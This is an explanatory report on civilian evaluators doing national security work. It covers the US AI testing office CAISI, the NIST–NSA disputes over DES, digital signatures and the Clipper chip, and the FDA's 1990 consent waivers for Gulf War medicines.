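# Civilian safety evaluators that take on national security work

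## What civilian evaluators do and what classification changes

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a small civilian office in the US Department of Commerce. It tests frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, for abilities that could endanger national security. For example, its staff test how much a model helps someone who wants to break into a computer network or make a chemical weapon. Some tests are pre-deployment evaluations, in which the developer gives the office a model before releasing it. By October 2026 the office had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but most of its record is under the old one.

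The office runs on $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In November 2026 it had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). Two former officials said the office's staff had also been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the findings might be altered or muted to suit the technology industry, while others thought closeness to the president could bring the office more money.

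The office still published some work. In July, weeks after the first reports of a halt, it released *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers a Chinese model. In November it asked for comments on draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where "uplift" means the help a model gives people beyond what they already know.

CAISI is a civilian evaluator, a public body outside the military and intelligence services that tests products or sets the standards for testing them. Another is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, an example ABC News also uses. It crashes cars with dummies inside them into walls, analyses the damage, shares the data with the public and sets national standards. Much of the trust in such a body comes from sharing the data, which is the step that national security work restricts most.

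CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which was called the National Bureau of Standards until 1988. NIST is a measurement laboratory that also writes technical standards, including encryption standards that federal agencies must use and that much of the world's software also uses. It has little power to compel private companies, so its influence depends on whether others choose to use its work.

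The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has far more power. A company generally may not sell a new medicine in the US until the FDA has judged it safe and effective, based largely on trial data.

The National Security Agency (NSA) is part of the Defense Department, not a civilian evaluator. It intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's secrets. By August 2026 it had taken a key role in the government's voluntary programme for testing AI models, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*.

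### Mandate, access and credibility

A civilian evaluator's mandate is what law, an executive order or an agreement requires or allows it to do. CAISI's mandate includes aims that can conflict. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the office's web page, names it as industry's main point of contact in the government and gives it the lead on "unclassified evaluations" of capabilities that may threaten national security. The page also gives it the job of guarding American technology against burdensome foreign regulation. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for the office, two of which concern the spread of AI through the US economy and of American AI abroad. An office that has to both promote a product and find fault with it has an independence problem even before it handles classified information.

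An evaluator needs access to companies' models, ideally in a form that the public never sees. NIST's May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, states that developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests. A tester who gets only refusals learns little about what the model could do for someone who bypassed its safeguards. By the time of the announcement, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. This access depends on voluntary agreements, so a company that loses confidence in CAISI can withhold its next model.

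Access also includes knowledge held by other parts of the state, some of it secret, such as which steps in building a weapon are hard and which errors would ruin the attempt.

Credibility is an audience's readiness to rely on a finding without repeating the work. It has to be split by audience, because the people who rely on an evaluator look for different things:

- **The companies tested** care about competence and discretion. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* presents government expertise as something that helps the company anticipate national security risks. In a letter of June 2026, which the office of Senator Ted Budd released under the title *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), the senator called NIST's experts a trusted resource for leading developers. That is a politician's judgement,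 though OpenAI too has asked policymakers to give the office more support.
- **Outside experts** want the method and the data. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), warned against accepting AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith" in place of verifiable evidence, and a government test result invites the same demand.
- **The public** can seldom judge a method. It has to go by cruder signs, such as whom the office answers to and whether it reports bad news.
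- **Foreign governments** ask whether they can act on a result, or put their own name to it. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) did so in July 2026, when it and CAISI jointly tested the Chinese model Kimi K3.

An evaluator can gain credibility with one of these audiences and lose it with another. Cleared staff and secure rooms may make a company more willing to share an unreleased model, but outside experts can no longer see how the model is tested. Companies also have reasons to be cautious about sharing. The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), pointed out that companies that join the government's voluntary review may face more probing questions about how they built and trained a model, and that a federal store of sensitive model details could become a target for attackers.

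### How classification works

The state restricts classified information by law to people who hold a clearance and need the information for their work. In the US, a 2009 executive order set out three levels, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, based on how much damage disclosure could be expected to do to national security. Information about nuclear weapons comes under a separate law, the Atomic Energy Act. The government interprets that act to mean that information about weapon design is classified from the moment anyone produces it, whether or not an official has marked it.

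A clearance requires a background investigation, which can take months, and non-citizens are generally not eligible. To see a particular file, the holder must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a "need to know". Someone who already controls the information, usually in the agency that owns it, decides whether the holder has that need. Work on the most sensitive material takes place in secure rooms, without personal phones and on computers cut off from the public internet.

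The need for approved computers complicates AI testing because a frontier model normally runs on servers that its developer controls. A tester who typed a secret question into it over an ordinary connection would disclose the question to the company. To include the question in a test, the model has to be moved into an approved environment. The agreements that CAISI signed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 support testing in classified environments, according to NIST.

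Nuclear weapons show why an evaluator might accept these conditions. Suppose a model with its safeguards off gives a confident three-page answer to a question about weapon design. A tester without a clearance can record that the model answered, but perhaps only someone with access to secret weapon data can judge whether the physics is correct or contains a mistake that would delay a builder by years. In the US, most such people work for the Department of Energy, its laboratories or the military. Without their help, the evaluator can measure the model's willingness to answer but not how dangerous the answer is.

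With their help, the remaining difficulty is reporting the results. The answer key is secret, and the questions may be too. Announcing that a model got a particular question right confirms its answer. A total score over many questions reveals much less, but gives an outside reader almost nothing to check.

The evaluator also loses final control over publication. A report that draws on a classified source generally has to carry the source's marking, and only the agency that imposed the marking or a higher authority can remove it. Reviewers need a clearance and a need to know, so most of the people who might catch an error are people to whom an agency with a stake in the report has given access. A developer without cleared staff may receive only an outline of what the government found in its model. The 2009 order forbids officials to classify information to hide mistakes or avoid embarrassment,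 but the people best placed to notice a violation are already bound to secrecy.

Members of the public can request government records under the Freedom of Information Act, but the act exempts properly classified material. A judge may inspect a disputed record in private, but courts usually defer to the agency on national security. Other exemptions protect trade secrets and internal deliberations, so an agency could withhold a report on an unreleased model even if the report is unclassified.

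A dispute in 2026 shows what a request can yield. The White House finalised its voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August, but it was still unpublished in September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for the records and obtained 132 pages, which revealed the framework only "very partly", according to Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026). The White House's cyber office declined to produce key documents despite an agreement with the nonprofit that month, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

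Evaluators also keep secrets for reasons unrelated to classification. In October 2026 Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 questions, developed with CAISI, about chemistry with both harmless and harmful uses. Scale keeps the questions private because models can learn a widely available test and then score well on it without being any more capable, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Classification also doesn't seem to explain the halt to CAISI's reports. The office's mandate covers unclassified evaluations, and Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* attributes the halt to a direction from administration officials.

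### Five questions to ask of each case

The word "independent" is too vague for comparing a drug regulator with an office that tests AI models, but five narrower questions make the comparison possible.

1. **Who sets the standard?** This covers the choice of what to measure as well as the pass mark.
2. **Who judges a product against it?** An agency can write a sound test and leave the marking to someone with an interest in the result.
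3. **Who may publish?** An evaluator may be free to reach any conclusion it likes and still need another office's permission to announce it.
4. **Who outside can check?** Checking takes more than a published score. Someone needs the test, the product in the version tested, and the right to report a different answer.
5. **Who else uses the results?** A finding that a model is good at breaking into networks is a warning to a software company and an opportunity to an agency that breaks into networks for a living. In June 2026 President Trump directed the national security agencies to work with industry on making the most advanced models broadly available to their staff, as the Congressional Research Service recounts.

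The answers can differ a good deal even between unclassified tests. For DualChem, the government chose chemistry as the subject, and Scale tested about 30 frontier models and released the results. The models were right about half the time, and the best reached roughly 67%. The questions are not public, so a chemist who doubted those figures could not easily rerun the test.

The joint British and American test of Kimi K3 is easier to check, at least in part. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a score of 32% on ExploitBench, a public set of 41 tasks from Carnegie Mellon University in which a model tries to turn known software flaws into working attacks. The developer, Moonshot AI, planned to release the model's weights, the numbers that make it run, which would let an outside laboratory repeat the test. But the two institutes tested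 the American models in versions that the public cannot get, with system-level safeguards disabled. An outsider could therefore confirm the Chinese model's score but not the gap between it and the American models.

### Borrowing expertise, serving a customer, losing the task

Civilian evaluators take on national security work in different ways, which carry different risks. In the least risky arrangement, the evaluator draws on secret expertise but makes its own judgements. CAISI does this through the TRAINS Taskforce, whose specialists from several agencies take part in its evaluations and comment on them. The risk is that the evaluator cannot check the expertise it relies on. This problem hurt NIST when it adopted Dual EC, a method for generating random numbers that the NSA had designed, as a standard.

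An evaluator can also serve a defence customer, as the FDA did when the Pentagon wanted medicines for soldiers facing chemical and biological weapons. The pressure then comes from a powerful customer with an urgent need, who asks the evaluator to relax a rule it applies to everyone else. Secrecy may play only a small part.

The task can also pass to a security agency. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, called for a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking abilities. The Congressional Research Service lists the NSA first among the agencies responsible for the benchmark. It does not list NIST among them, but it does list NIST under a separate task, designing a voluntary framework for companies to disclose their models. Gizmodo reported that some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. An evaluator in this position may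 keep its staff and continue testing while another body issues the finding that carries official weight.

These arrangements can overlap. In 2026, CAISI was borrowing expertise from the security agencies while part of its task moved to them. An evaluator's independence also faces threats besides secrecy and defence work. In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director, according to a report relayed in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The move could weaken the office's independence even if every test it ran stayed unclassified.

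## 1972–1999: the dispute over who secures civilian computers

NIST, then called the National Bureau of Standards (NBS), began drawing on the NSA's expertise in the early 1970s. Federal agencies were moving personal records onto computers, and a 1965 law had made NBS responsible for the government's computer standards. NBS decided that agencies needed a single standard method of encrypting unclassified data, but it lacked the cryptographers to evaluate one. NBS officials asked the NSA for help because it had that expertise, as the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978) recounts.

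The NSA had a conflict of interest. Strong encryption protects the government's secrets, but anyone in the world could use a published standard, so a strong one would also make foreign communications harder to read.

NBS asked for proposals in May 1973, received few, and asked again in August 1974. IBM, which had built an encryption system for cash machines, submitted a design. NBS consulted the NSA, judged IBM's design the best, and in 1977 adopted it as the Data Encryption Standard (DES).

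### How DES works

DES is a block cipher, which means it scrambles data in blocks of a fixed size, in this case 64 bits, or enough for eight characters. It does this using a secret 56-bit key, but the method is public. Two banks that share a key can read each other's messages, while a thief who knows the method but not the key should learn nothing from them.

The cipher splits each block into halves and runs them through 16 rounds. Each round mixes one half with 48 bits from the key, passes the result through eight small tables called S-boxes, shuffles the output, and combines it with the other half. Someone with the key can undo the rounds in reverse order.

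Each S-box takes six bits and returns four, so it has 2^6, or 64, entries. DES depends on the S-boxes for most of its security because every other step is linear, so an attacker could write those steps as simple equations and solve them for the key. Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, noted that with linear S-boxes the whole cipher would be "trivially broken". NBS published all eight tables, but neither it nor IBM explained how the designers had chosen the numbers.

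### The short key

An attacker who finds no weakness in a cipher can still try every key. A 56-bit key has 2^56 possible values:

2^56 = 72,057,594,037,927,936 ≈ 7.2 × 10^16

Whether that is enough depends on how fast a machine can test keys. At a workshop in August 1976, NBS officials said that their existing machines would need 17,000 years to test every key, which works out at about 134,000 keys a second. Most participants thought that a purpose-built machine costing $10 million to $12 million could finish in six months to ten years. One scientist predicted that by 1990 a $72 million machine could do it in a day.

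In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built such a machine for less than $250,000. It tested about 90 billion keys a second, so trying all 7.2 × 10^16 keys would take about 800,000 seconds, or a little over nine days. On average, it would find the right key halfway through. In a public contest that July, the machine found the key in 56 hours, after trying about a quarter of the possibilities.

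Each additional bit doubles the search time, so a full search of 64-bit keys on the same machine would have taken about six and a half years.

### The unexplained tables

Many outsiders were more suspicious of the S-boxes, because carefully chosen numbers might hide a "trapdoor", a shortcut known only to the NSA. NBS held another workshop to ask experts about the cipher's mathematics. Branstad, Gait and Katzke's *Workshop on Cryptography in Support of Computer Security* dates it to September 1976, while the Senate committee dates it to a year later. According to the committee, the participants concluded that DES was sound but complained that IBM would not share all its design criteria. IBM replied that the NSA's tests had turned up sensitive information, which the NSA had asked it not to discuss.

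In April 1978, after an investigation, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence cleared the NSA of sabotaging DES. It found that the NSA had "convinced IBM that a reduced key size was sufficient", had "indirectly assisted" with the S-boxes, and "did not tamper with the design of the algorithm in any way". IBM had made all the decisions and agreed that the key was long enough for commercial use. Most of the scientists the committee consulted expected DES to be adequate for at least five to ten years. The NSA had also recommended DES to the Federal Reserve for transferring funds, which it probably would not have done if it thought the cipher was easy to break.

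But the committee's full study, which drew on interviews and more than 200 pages of documents, was classified. The public got only a few pages of conclusions, so sceptics had to trust the committee much as NBS had trusted the NSA.

Coppersmith, who had helped design the S-boxes at IBM, finally explained in 1994 that the team had built them to resist differential cryptanalysis. IBM knew about this attack by 1974, but academic researchers published it only around 1990.

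The attacker has the target machine encrypt many pairs of messages that differ in a known way. Write a and b for the bits of the two messages that enter an S-box, k for the key bits, and ⊕ for an operation that compares two strings bit by bit and gives a 1 wherever they differ. Then:

(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b

The key cancels out, so the attacker knows the difference between the two inputs without knowing the key. If an S-box tends to turn a particular input difference into a particular output difference, the attacker can follow the likely pattern from round to round and work back to parts of the key.

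IBM's rules limited this tendency. For any input difference, an S-box has 32 possible pairs of inputs, and the designers allowed at most eight of them to produce the same output difference. A guess about one S-box is therefore right at most a quarter of the time, and a guess about a chain of n S-boxes at most about (1/4)^n of the time. Other rules forced any pattern to pass through many S-boxes. As a result, the best published version of the attack needed about 1.6 × 10^14 messages chosen by the attacker and encrypted on the victim's machine, which Coppersmith considered infeasible.

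Coppersmith had an obvious interest in defending the design. But the tables had been public since the 1970s, so anyone could check them against the rules, and outside researchers had already found several of the rules by studying the tables. Because readers can test its claims, his paper is a better answer to the trapdoor theory than the Senate's summary. It is less clear how much credit the NSA deserves. Coppersmith credits the IBM team with knowing about the attack and mentions only "technical advice" from the NSA, which fits the committee's finding that the agency's help was indirect.

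IBM had a real reason to keep the attack secret, since it worked against many other ciphers. After discussions with the NSA, the company stayed quiet to preserve an American advantage. But the silence also hid the difference between the NSA's good and bad influence. The agency had helped, at least indirectly, with tables that turned out to be strong, and had argued for a key that turned out to be too short. Outsiders could calculate that the key was too short, but for more than a decade they could not tell whether the secrecy about the tables hid a weakness or a strength.

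The outsiders best able to check also depended on government money. The Senate committee found no pressure on the National Science Foundation to refuse grants for cryptography, but NSA officials had expressed concern about some of the grants. The foundation had also agreed to let the NSA help review proposals. The foundation regarded the NSA as the only place in the government with competent cryptographers.

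### Who sets the civilian standards

NBS had asked for the NSA's help with DES, but in September 1984 President Reagan signed a directive, NSDD-145, that put the NSA above it. The directive, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), made the NSA's director the "National Manager" for the security of government computers and telecommunications, with authority to "review and approve all standards, techniques, systems and equipments". NBS was to issue only such computer security standards "as the Steering Group may approve". The president's national security adviser chaired that group, which included the secretaries of state, the treasury and defense but not the secretary of commerce, who was responsible for NBS.

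The directive applied to civilian agencies because it covered "sensitive, but unclassified" information whose loss could harm national security, and it did not define the term. In *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive (NSDD) 145 on Civil Agencies*, Reed (1985) of the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditors, told a House subcommittee that a broad reading might include the Transportation Department's records of hazardous materials, flight safety data, and the Federal Reserve's information on monetary policy. Federal computer security was poor, and Reed called the directive a positive step. But he warned that it would confuse responsibilities already assigned by law, and he noted that 10 of the 22 members of the committee writing the detailed policies came from the Defense Department.

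In October 1986 the Systems Security Steering Group, then under John Poindexter, issued its *National Policy on Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information in Federal Government*. Although the title refers only to federal systems, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, describes the policy on its page *Computer Security Act of 1987* as extending the NSA's authority to computers outside the government. EPIC also obtained an internal memo in which an NSA official wrote that the agency had "engineered" the 1984 directive.

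Congress responded with the *Computer Security Act of 1987*, which Reagan signed in January 1988. It gave NBS "responsibility for developing standards and guidelines for Federal computer systems", except for classified systems and certain military and intelligence ones. NBS had to draw on the NSA's guidelines, but only "to the extent that the National Bureau of Standards determines" that they suited civilian needs.

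Under the act, the president could also reject or change an NBS standard, including for national security reasons. The president could not delegate that power, and had to notify two committees of Congress and publish the decision.

### The 1989 memorandum

The law left the two agencies to work out how they would cooperate. In March 1989 Raymond Kammer, acting director of what was now NIST, and Vice Admiral William Studeman, director of the NSA, signed a memorandum of understanding. *Information Security and Privacy in Network Environments* (1994), a study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, reprints it in full.

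Under the memorandum, NIST would ask for the NSA's assistance "on all matters related to cryptographic algorithms". The agencies set up a Technical Working Group with three members from each side. Before anything became public, the group was to review "all matters regarding technical systems security techniques" that NIST planned to develop to protect sensitive information, to ensure that they were consistent with national security. If the agencies could not agree within 60 days, either could take the dispute to the secretaries of defense and commerce, and it could then go to the president through the National Security Council. Neither agency could act on the issue until it was resolved.

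The group's equal numbers favoured the NSA, because a deadlock stopped NIST's project without harming the NSA. The NSA could object to a standard before the public knew it was under discussion, so it did not need to persuade a president to reject the standard in public.

GAO made much the same objection that May. Socolar (1989), in *National Institute of Standards and Technology and the National Security Agency's Memorandum of Understanding*, told a House subcommittee that the text appeared to invite the president to block standards early, without notice to Congress. He had three other complaints:

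- The memorandum listed research that the NSA would do on computer security but none that NIST would do.
- NIST had to accept the NSA's security ratings of computer products without evaluating the products again.
- Agencies could ask the NSA to assess foreign intelligence threats to their systems, and the text did not mention NIST's own duty to study the weaknesses of those systems.

Socolar said the NSA appeared to retain "an influence the act was designed to diminish". He also pointed out that the memorandum did not legally bind the secretary of commerce, and that NIST might still exercise strong control in practice.

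The agencies defended the memorandum in a letter to Congress that December. They argued that accepting the NSA's ratings followed what Congress had wanted, because companies had feared having to pass two sets of tests. Their defence of early review was stronger. NIST involved the public years before it issued a standard, so a presidential veto at the end would come too late to keep a strong encryption technique out of circulation. They also said that the appeal procedure applied only to matters that might harm national security.

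That is a serious argument for some kind of private review, but it doesn't explain why the review had to cover every security technique, or why a project had to stop without notice to Congress. The agencies attached their letter to the memorandum but did not change its operative text. In January 1990, House committee staff still complained that the working group served only to delay NIST's work.

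The president narrowed the NSA's formal authority in July 1990, when the White House's *National Security Directive 42* replaced NSDD-145, the directive of 1984. According to NIETP's *National Authority*, a page from an NSA training programme, the new directive made the agency's director the manager for national security systems, a narrower set of systems than NSDD-145 had covered. In a 1991 bulletin, NIST told agencies to come to it for help with unclassified systems and explained that a classified directive set out the NSA's responsibilities, so the boundary between the two agencies was partly secret.

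NIST's right to reject the NSA's advice was of little use without staff who could assess that advice. Its computer security budget had nearly quadrupled since the act, but in 1994 it was still only about $4.4 million, and the programme had about 38 staff. Other agencies, mainly the Defense Department, provided additional money that made up 30 to 40 percent of the programme's total funding, according to the Office of Technology Assessment. Congress later required NIST to consult the NSA. In 2014, NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology was still urging NIST, in *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process*, to hire more experts so that it could assess the NSA's advice and "reject it when warranted".

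### Signatures without encryption

The Digital Signature Standard shows how the arrangement worked. A digital signature proves who sent an electronic document and that nobody has altered it. It relies on public-key cryptography, in which each person has a private key for signing and a public key that anyone can use to check the signature. Some public-key methods can also encrypt messages, or let two strangers agree on a secret key over an open line. Those uses make it harder for an agency to read the communications it intercepts, whereas a signature leaves the message readable.

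GAO later found that NBS first asked for public-key methods in June 1982 and dropped the project at the NSA's request. NIST took it up again in 1989 through the working group. Its members preferred RSA, the most widely accepted method, which could both encrypt and sign. NIST ended up with a method developed with NSA funding that could only sign.

The documents allow two explanations for why NIST did not choose RSA as its signature standard. One is that RSA was patented and NIST wanted a standard that people could use without paying royalties. The other is that it wanted a technology that did signatures "and nothing else", as a NIST official told Congress. NSA officials said the released records gave an incomplete picture and that NIST's management had agreed with them about developing a signature standard. Still, GAO concluded that NIST had followed the NSA's lead on certain cryptographic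 standards.

Public review strengthened the standard, but outsiders had no say in the earlier decision to leave out encryption. NIST's 1991 draft used a 512-bit modulus, the large number on which the method's security partly depends. After critics called it weak, NIST and the NSA raised the maximum to 1,024 bits. NIST issued the standard in May 1994, almost 12 years after its first request.

NIST and NSA officials told the Office of Technology Assessment that nobody had ever used the act's formal veto, which they cited as evidence that the relationship worked well. The office replied that an arrangement satisfactory to both agencies was not necessarily what Congress had intended. The veto may equally have gone unused because the NSA could settle its objections in the working group and no longer needed it.

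### The Clipper chip

NIST went further in 1993, when the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, a device that encrypted telephone calls with SKIPJACK, a secret NSA cipher. Under an arrangement called key escrow, the government would hold a copy of each chip's key in two parts, one at NIST and one at the Treasury Department. Investigators with legal authority for a wiretap could collect both parts and listen to the calls.

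In February 1994 NIST adopted the system as a voluntary standard. People trusted NIST to recommend good security, but by June it was also keeping parts of the keys to 17,000 chips so that the police could use them. It had estimated that the two escrow offices would cost about $16 million a year to run, more than three times its annual appropriation for computer security.

Because SKIPJACK was secret, manufacturers could supply it only in tamper-resistant chips, and buyers had to trust that it was strong. The government let five outside cryptographers examine it, and they reported no significant weakness. This review was more than outsiders had been offered on the S-boxes, but it satisfied few critics. Whitfield Diffie, a co-inventor of public-key cryptography, told Congress that a Commerce Department standard seemed to be "under the effective control of a Department of Defense agency".

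The most damaging flaw was in the escrow mechanism. With each call, the chip sent a short block of data that the police needed to identify the chip and recover the key for that call. The receiving chip worked only if the block passed a 16-bit check. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, realised that because 16 bits allow only 65,536 possibilities, a user could try random blocks until one passed, then hold an encrypted call that the police could not open. The Office of Technology Assessment thought a more open inspection before NIST issued the standard could have dealt with such problems.

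Few people outside the government bought the chip. The NSA declassified its cipher, SKIPJACK, in 1998, and within months academic cryptographers had found an attack on a version with 31 of its 32 rounds, though not on the full cipher. By then NIST was taking a different approach to replacing DES. In 1997 it invited designs from anywhere in the world, and it published 15 candidates for cryptographers to attack publicly.

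### The product evaluation partnership

In 1997 the two agencies also created the National Information Assurance Partnership to oversee security tests of commercial products such as firewalls and operating systems. Manufacturers paid private laboratories to test the products against criteria that the United States had developed with Canada and several European countries. NIST accredited the laboratories, and the two agencies jointly checked the results.

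The partnership gave manufacturers a civilian agency to deal with and a certificate that other countries would recognise. But from 2002 federal policy required such evaluations for products used in national security systems, which were the NSA's responsibility. NIST later stopped helping to run the partnership, and the NSA took sole charge. Congress did not have to change NIST's mandate for this to happen, and there was no public directive like NSDD-145 or the 2026 Executive Order 14409 on AI. NIST still accredits the laboratories, but the NSA approves the requirements they test against and decides whether a product has passed.

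## 1990–2018: the FDA and medicines for soldiers

Unlike NIST, the FDA could refuse permission. To give soldiers an unapproved medicine against nerve gas or germ weapons, the Pentagon needed either FDA approval or an exception. It sought both between 1990 and 2017, and in 2017 Congress came close to letting the Pentagon authorise such products itself.

### The ordinary rule

The FDA approves a medicine only for a particular use, based mainly on trials in people. Without that approval, the medicine is "investigational" for that use, even if doctors already prescribe it for something else.

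Anyone who wants to use an investigational medicine must file a plan with the FDA and get approval from an institutional review board, a committee that protects the people who will receive the medicine. Doctors must also obtain informed consent, which means telling each person that the medicine is investigational, explaining the risks, and accepting a refusal.

The statute lets doctors skip consent when they "deem it not feasible" or think it contrary to the patient's interests. Until 1990, the FDA's regulations interpreted this to cover only cases where the patient's life was in danger, the patient could not communicate, there was no time to reach a legal representative, and no approved treatment was as likely to work.

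Defences against chemical weapons fit these rules badly. Nerve agents disable an enzyme that switches off signals from nerves to muscles. One of them, soman, locks onto the enzyme within minutes, after which the usual antidotes cannot free it. The drug pyridostigmine bromide occupies some of the enzyme beforehand and releases it over several hours, so a soldier who has taken it keeps a reserve of the enzyme that soman cannot disable. Doctors had long prescribed much larger doses for myasthenia gravis, a muscle disease. But proving that the drug saves people from soman would require exposing them to the nerve agent.

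Laboratory workers had taken botulinum toxoid, a vaccine against the poison that causes botulism, for more than 20 years, but researchers also had no ethical way to test whether it would protect people from a weapon that used the poison.

### The 1990 waiver

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and the US sent troops to Saudi Arabia. Iraq had already used chemical weapons against Iran and its own Kurdish population. On 30 August Pentagon officials asked the FDA for immediate relief from the consent requirement, according to *The History of the Interim Rule*, a chapter of a study by the research organisation RAND.

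The FDA first pointed to its export rules, which did not require consent for investigational products sent abroad and used there. Those rules could not cover troops who received a vaccine before leaving the US, so the FDA also agreed to draft a new regulation. Its officials asked who would decide if they judged a product unsuitable and the Pentagon wanted to deploy it anyway, but they got no answer at the meeting.

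The Pentagon could have issued its own rules, arguing that Congress never wrote the drug laws for battlefields. The RAND chapter suggests that the Pentagon went to the FDA partly because it wanted a civilian agency to ratify the decision. In October Enrique Mendez, the assistant secretary of defense for health affairs, proposed that the FDA's commissioner decide each case, which he said would assure "an objective review outside of military channels". The FDA's *Informed Consent for Human Drugs and Biologics* (1990), the notice that announced the new rule, reprints his letter.

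Mendez argued that a commander cannot excuse soldiers from a mission because they refuse a drug, and cannot justify sending them into nerve gas unprotected. He added that a soldier who collapses endangers everyone else in the unit. The FDA agreed, reasoning that if soldiers had to face the weapon anyway, letting them refuse the only satisfactory protection was against their interests.

The argument that a soldier who refuses a drug endangers the unit fails if the drug is useless or harmful. Nobody had shown that these products protected people against these weapons, so the argument depended largely on how carefully the FDA weighed the evidence for each one.

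The FDA published the rule, 21 CFR 50.23(d), on 21 December 1990. It took effect that day, before the public could comment. The commissioner could waive consent under these conditions:

- The Pentagon had to ask for a specific product, for a specific military operation involving combat or the immediate threat of it.
- An institutional review board had to approve giving the product without consent.
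- There had to be no satisfactory alternative, and withholding the product had to be contrary to the soldiers' best interests.
- The commissioner had to consider the strength of the evidence, the setting, the disease, and what the troops would learn about risks and benefits.
- A waiver ended after a year, unless the commissioner renewed it, or when the operation ended, if that was sooner.

A week later the Department of Defense asked for a waiver for pyridostigmine, and it also requested one for botulinum toxoid. In the few days they had, the FDA's reviewers acknowledged "less than full certainty" that pyridostigmine would work in people, but thought it reasonable to extrapolate from monkeys and other animals. They also noticed that Army manuals implied that human studies had proved the drug effective. The Pentagon then supplied an information sheet describing the evidence as coming from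 animals.

By 8 January 1991 the FDA's commissioner, David Kessler, had granted both waivers. For pyridostigmine, Kessler (1991) found in *Letter from David Kessler, M.D., Commissioner, Food and Drug Administration* that there was no satisfactory alternative "based upon your assessment of the military operation". The FDA could judge the pharmacology, but it relied on the Pentagon's assessment of the threat. It also trusted the Pentagon's promise to give all military personnel information about the drug, and Kessler based his decision on that promise.

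One safeguard had already failed when a military board approved giving botulinum toxoid without consent, after a different military review board had recommended giving it only with consent. The FDA learned of this after the war and could not establish whether the second board had known of the first board's conclusion (FDA, *Human Drugs and Biologics; Determination That Informed Consent Is NOT Feasible*, 1999).

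### Doe v. Sullivan

On 11 January 1991 a soldier in Saudi Arabia, using the name John Doe, sued the defense secretary and the health secretary, Louis Sullivan. Lawyers from Public Citizen, an advocacy group, represented him. A district judge dismissed the case within three weeks, ruling that courts could not review the military's decision to use the drugs, and that the decision was lawful in any case.

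The appeals court ruled on *John Doe v. Louis W. Sullivan* in July, after the war, and the judges disagreed about whether there was still anything to decide (Ginsburg and Thomas, 1991). Clarence Thomas, in dissent, thought the case had ended with the war. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, writing for the majority, replied that the rule remained in force and might be used again. She added that neither the Pentagon's requests nor the FDA's decisions had to be public, so soldiers might have no chance to sue before they received the drug.

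Ginsburg rejected the idea that courts could not review the rule because it concerned the military. Doe was asking whether a civilian agency had stayed within the law, which is an ordinary question for a court. But she found that it had. Doe's lawyers argued that consent is "feasible" whenever a person is able to give it, which was apparently how the FDA had understood the word until December 1990. Ginsburg thought consent could also be infeasible because combat made it impracticable, and since the statute was ambiguous, she deferred to the FDA's interpretation. The Supreme Court abandoned that kind of deference in 2024.

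A statute also barred the Pentagon from funding research on people without their consent. The Pentagon maintained that it was treating soldiers, not studying them, and the district judge agreed. Ginsburg did not need to settle the question, because the statute restricted the Pentagon and Doe was challenging an FDA rule. Her decision left the FDA responsible for a power that only the Pentagon could put into practice.

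### What nobody could find out afterwards

About 697,000 Americans served in the Gulf War. The Pentagon estimated that about 250,000 of them took at least one dose of pyridostigmine and about 8,000 received botulinum toxoid, according to the *Interim Report* (1996) of the Presidential Advisory Committee on Gulf War Veterans' Illnesses. In 1994, a Pentagon task force had reported that nearly all US troops were issued pyridostigmine, but officials later recognized that this was wrong.

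Pyridostigmine use was hard to track because soldiers took the drug themselves. Each received a pack of 21 tablets, a week's supply at one every eight hours, and unit commanders decided when to start and stop. The best figures came from the XVIII Airborne Corps, which told 41,650 soldiers to take it. About half had side effects, mostly tolerable, and there were 483 visits to clinics or aid stations. These figures can help assess the drug's effects in the first week, but not whether it made anyone ill years later.

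The FDA's *Letter from Department of Health and Human Services to Edward D. Martin* (July 1997) lists the waiver conditions that the Pentagon broke. A main condition was to give everyone the information on pyridostigmine, and the Pentagon had not done so. It blamed the short time between the waiver and the fighting. In its own survey, 47 percent of respondents said they had received inadequate information. The FDA later concluded that some soldiers had taken the wrong amount, or ignored orders to take the drug, because they knew too little about it.

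The main attempt to collect reports of side effects also failed. The Army sent questionnaires to 42 medical units after the war, and 23 replied. It asked how many people each unit was responsible for, so that it could work out how common the side effects were, but most of the units that replied counted only their own medical staff.

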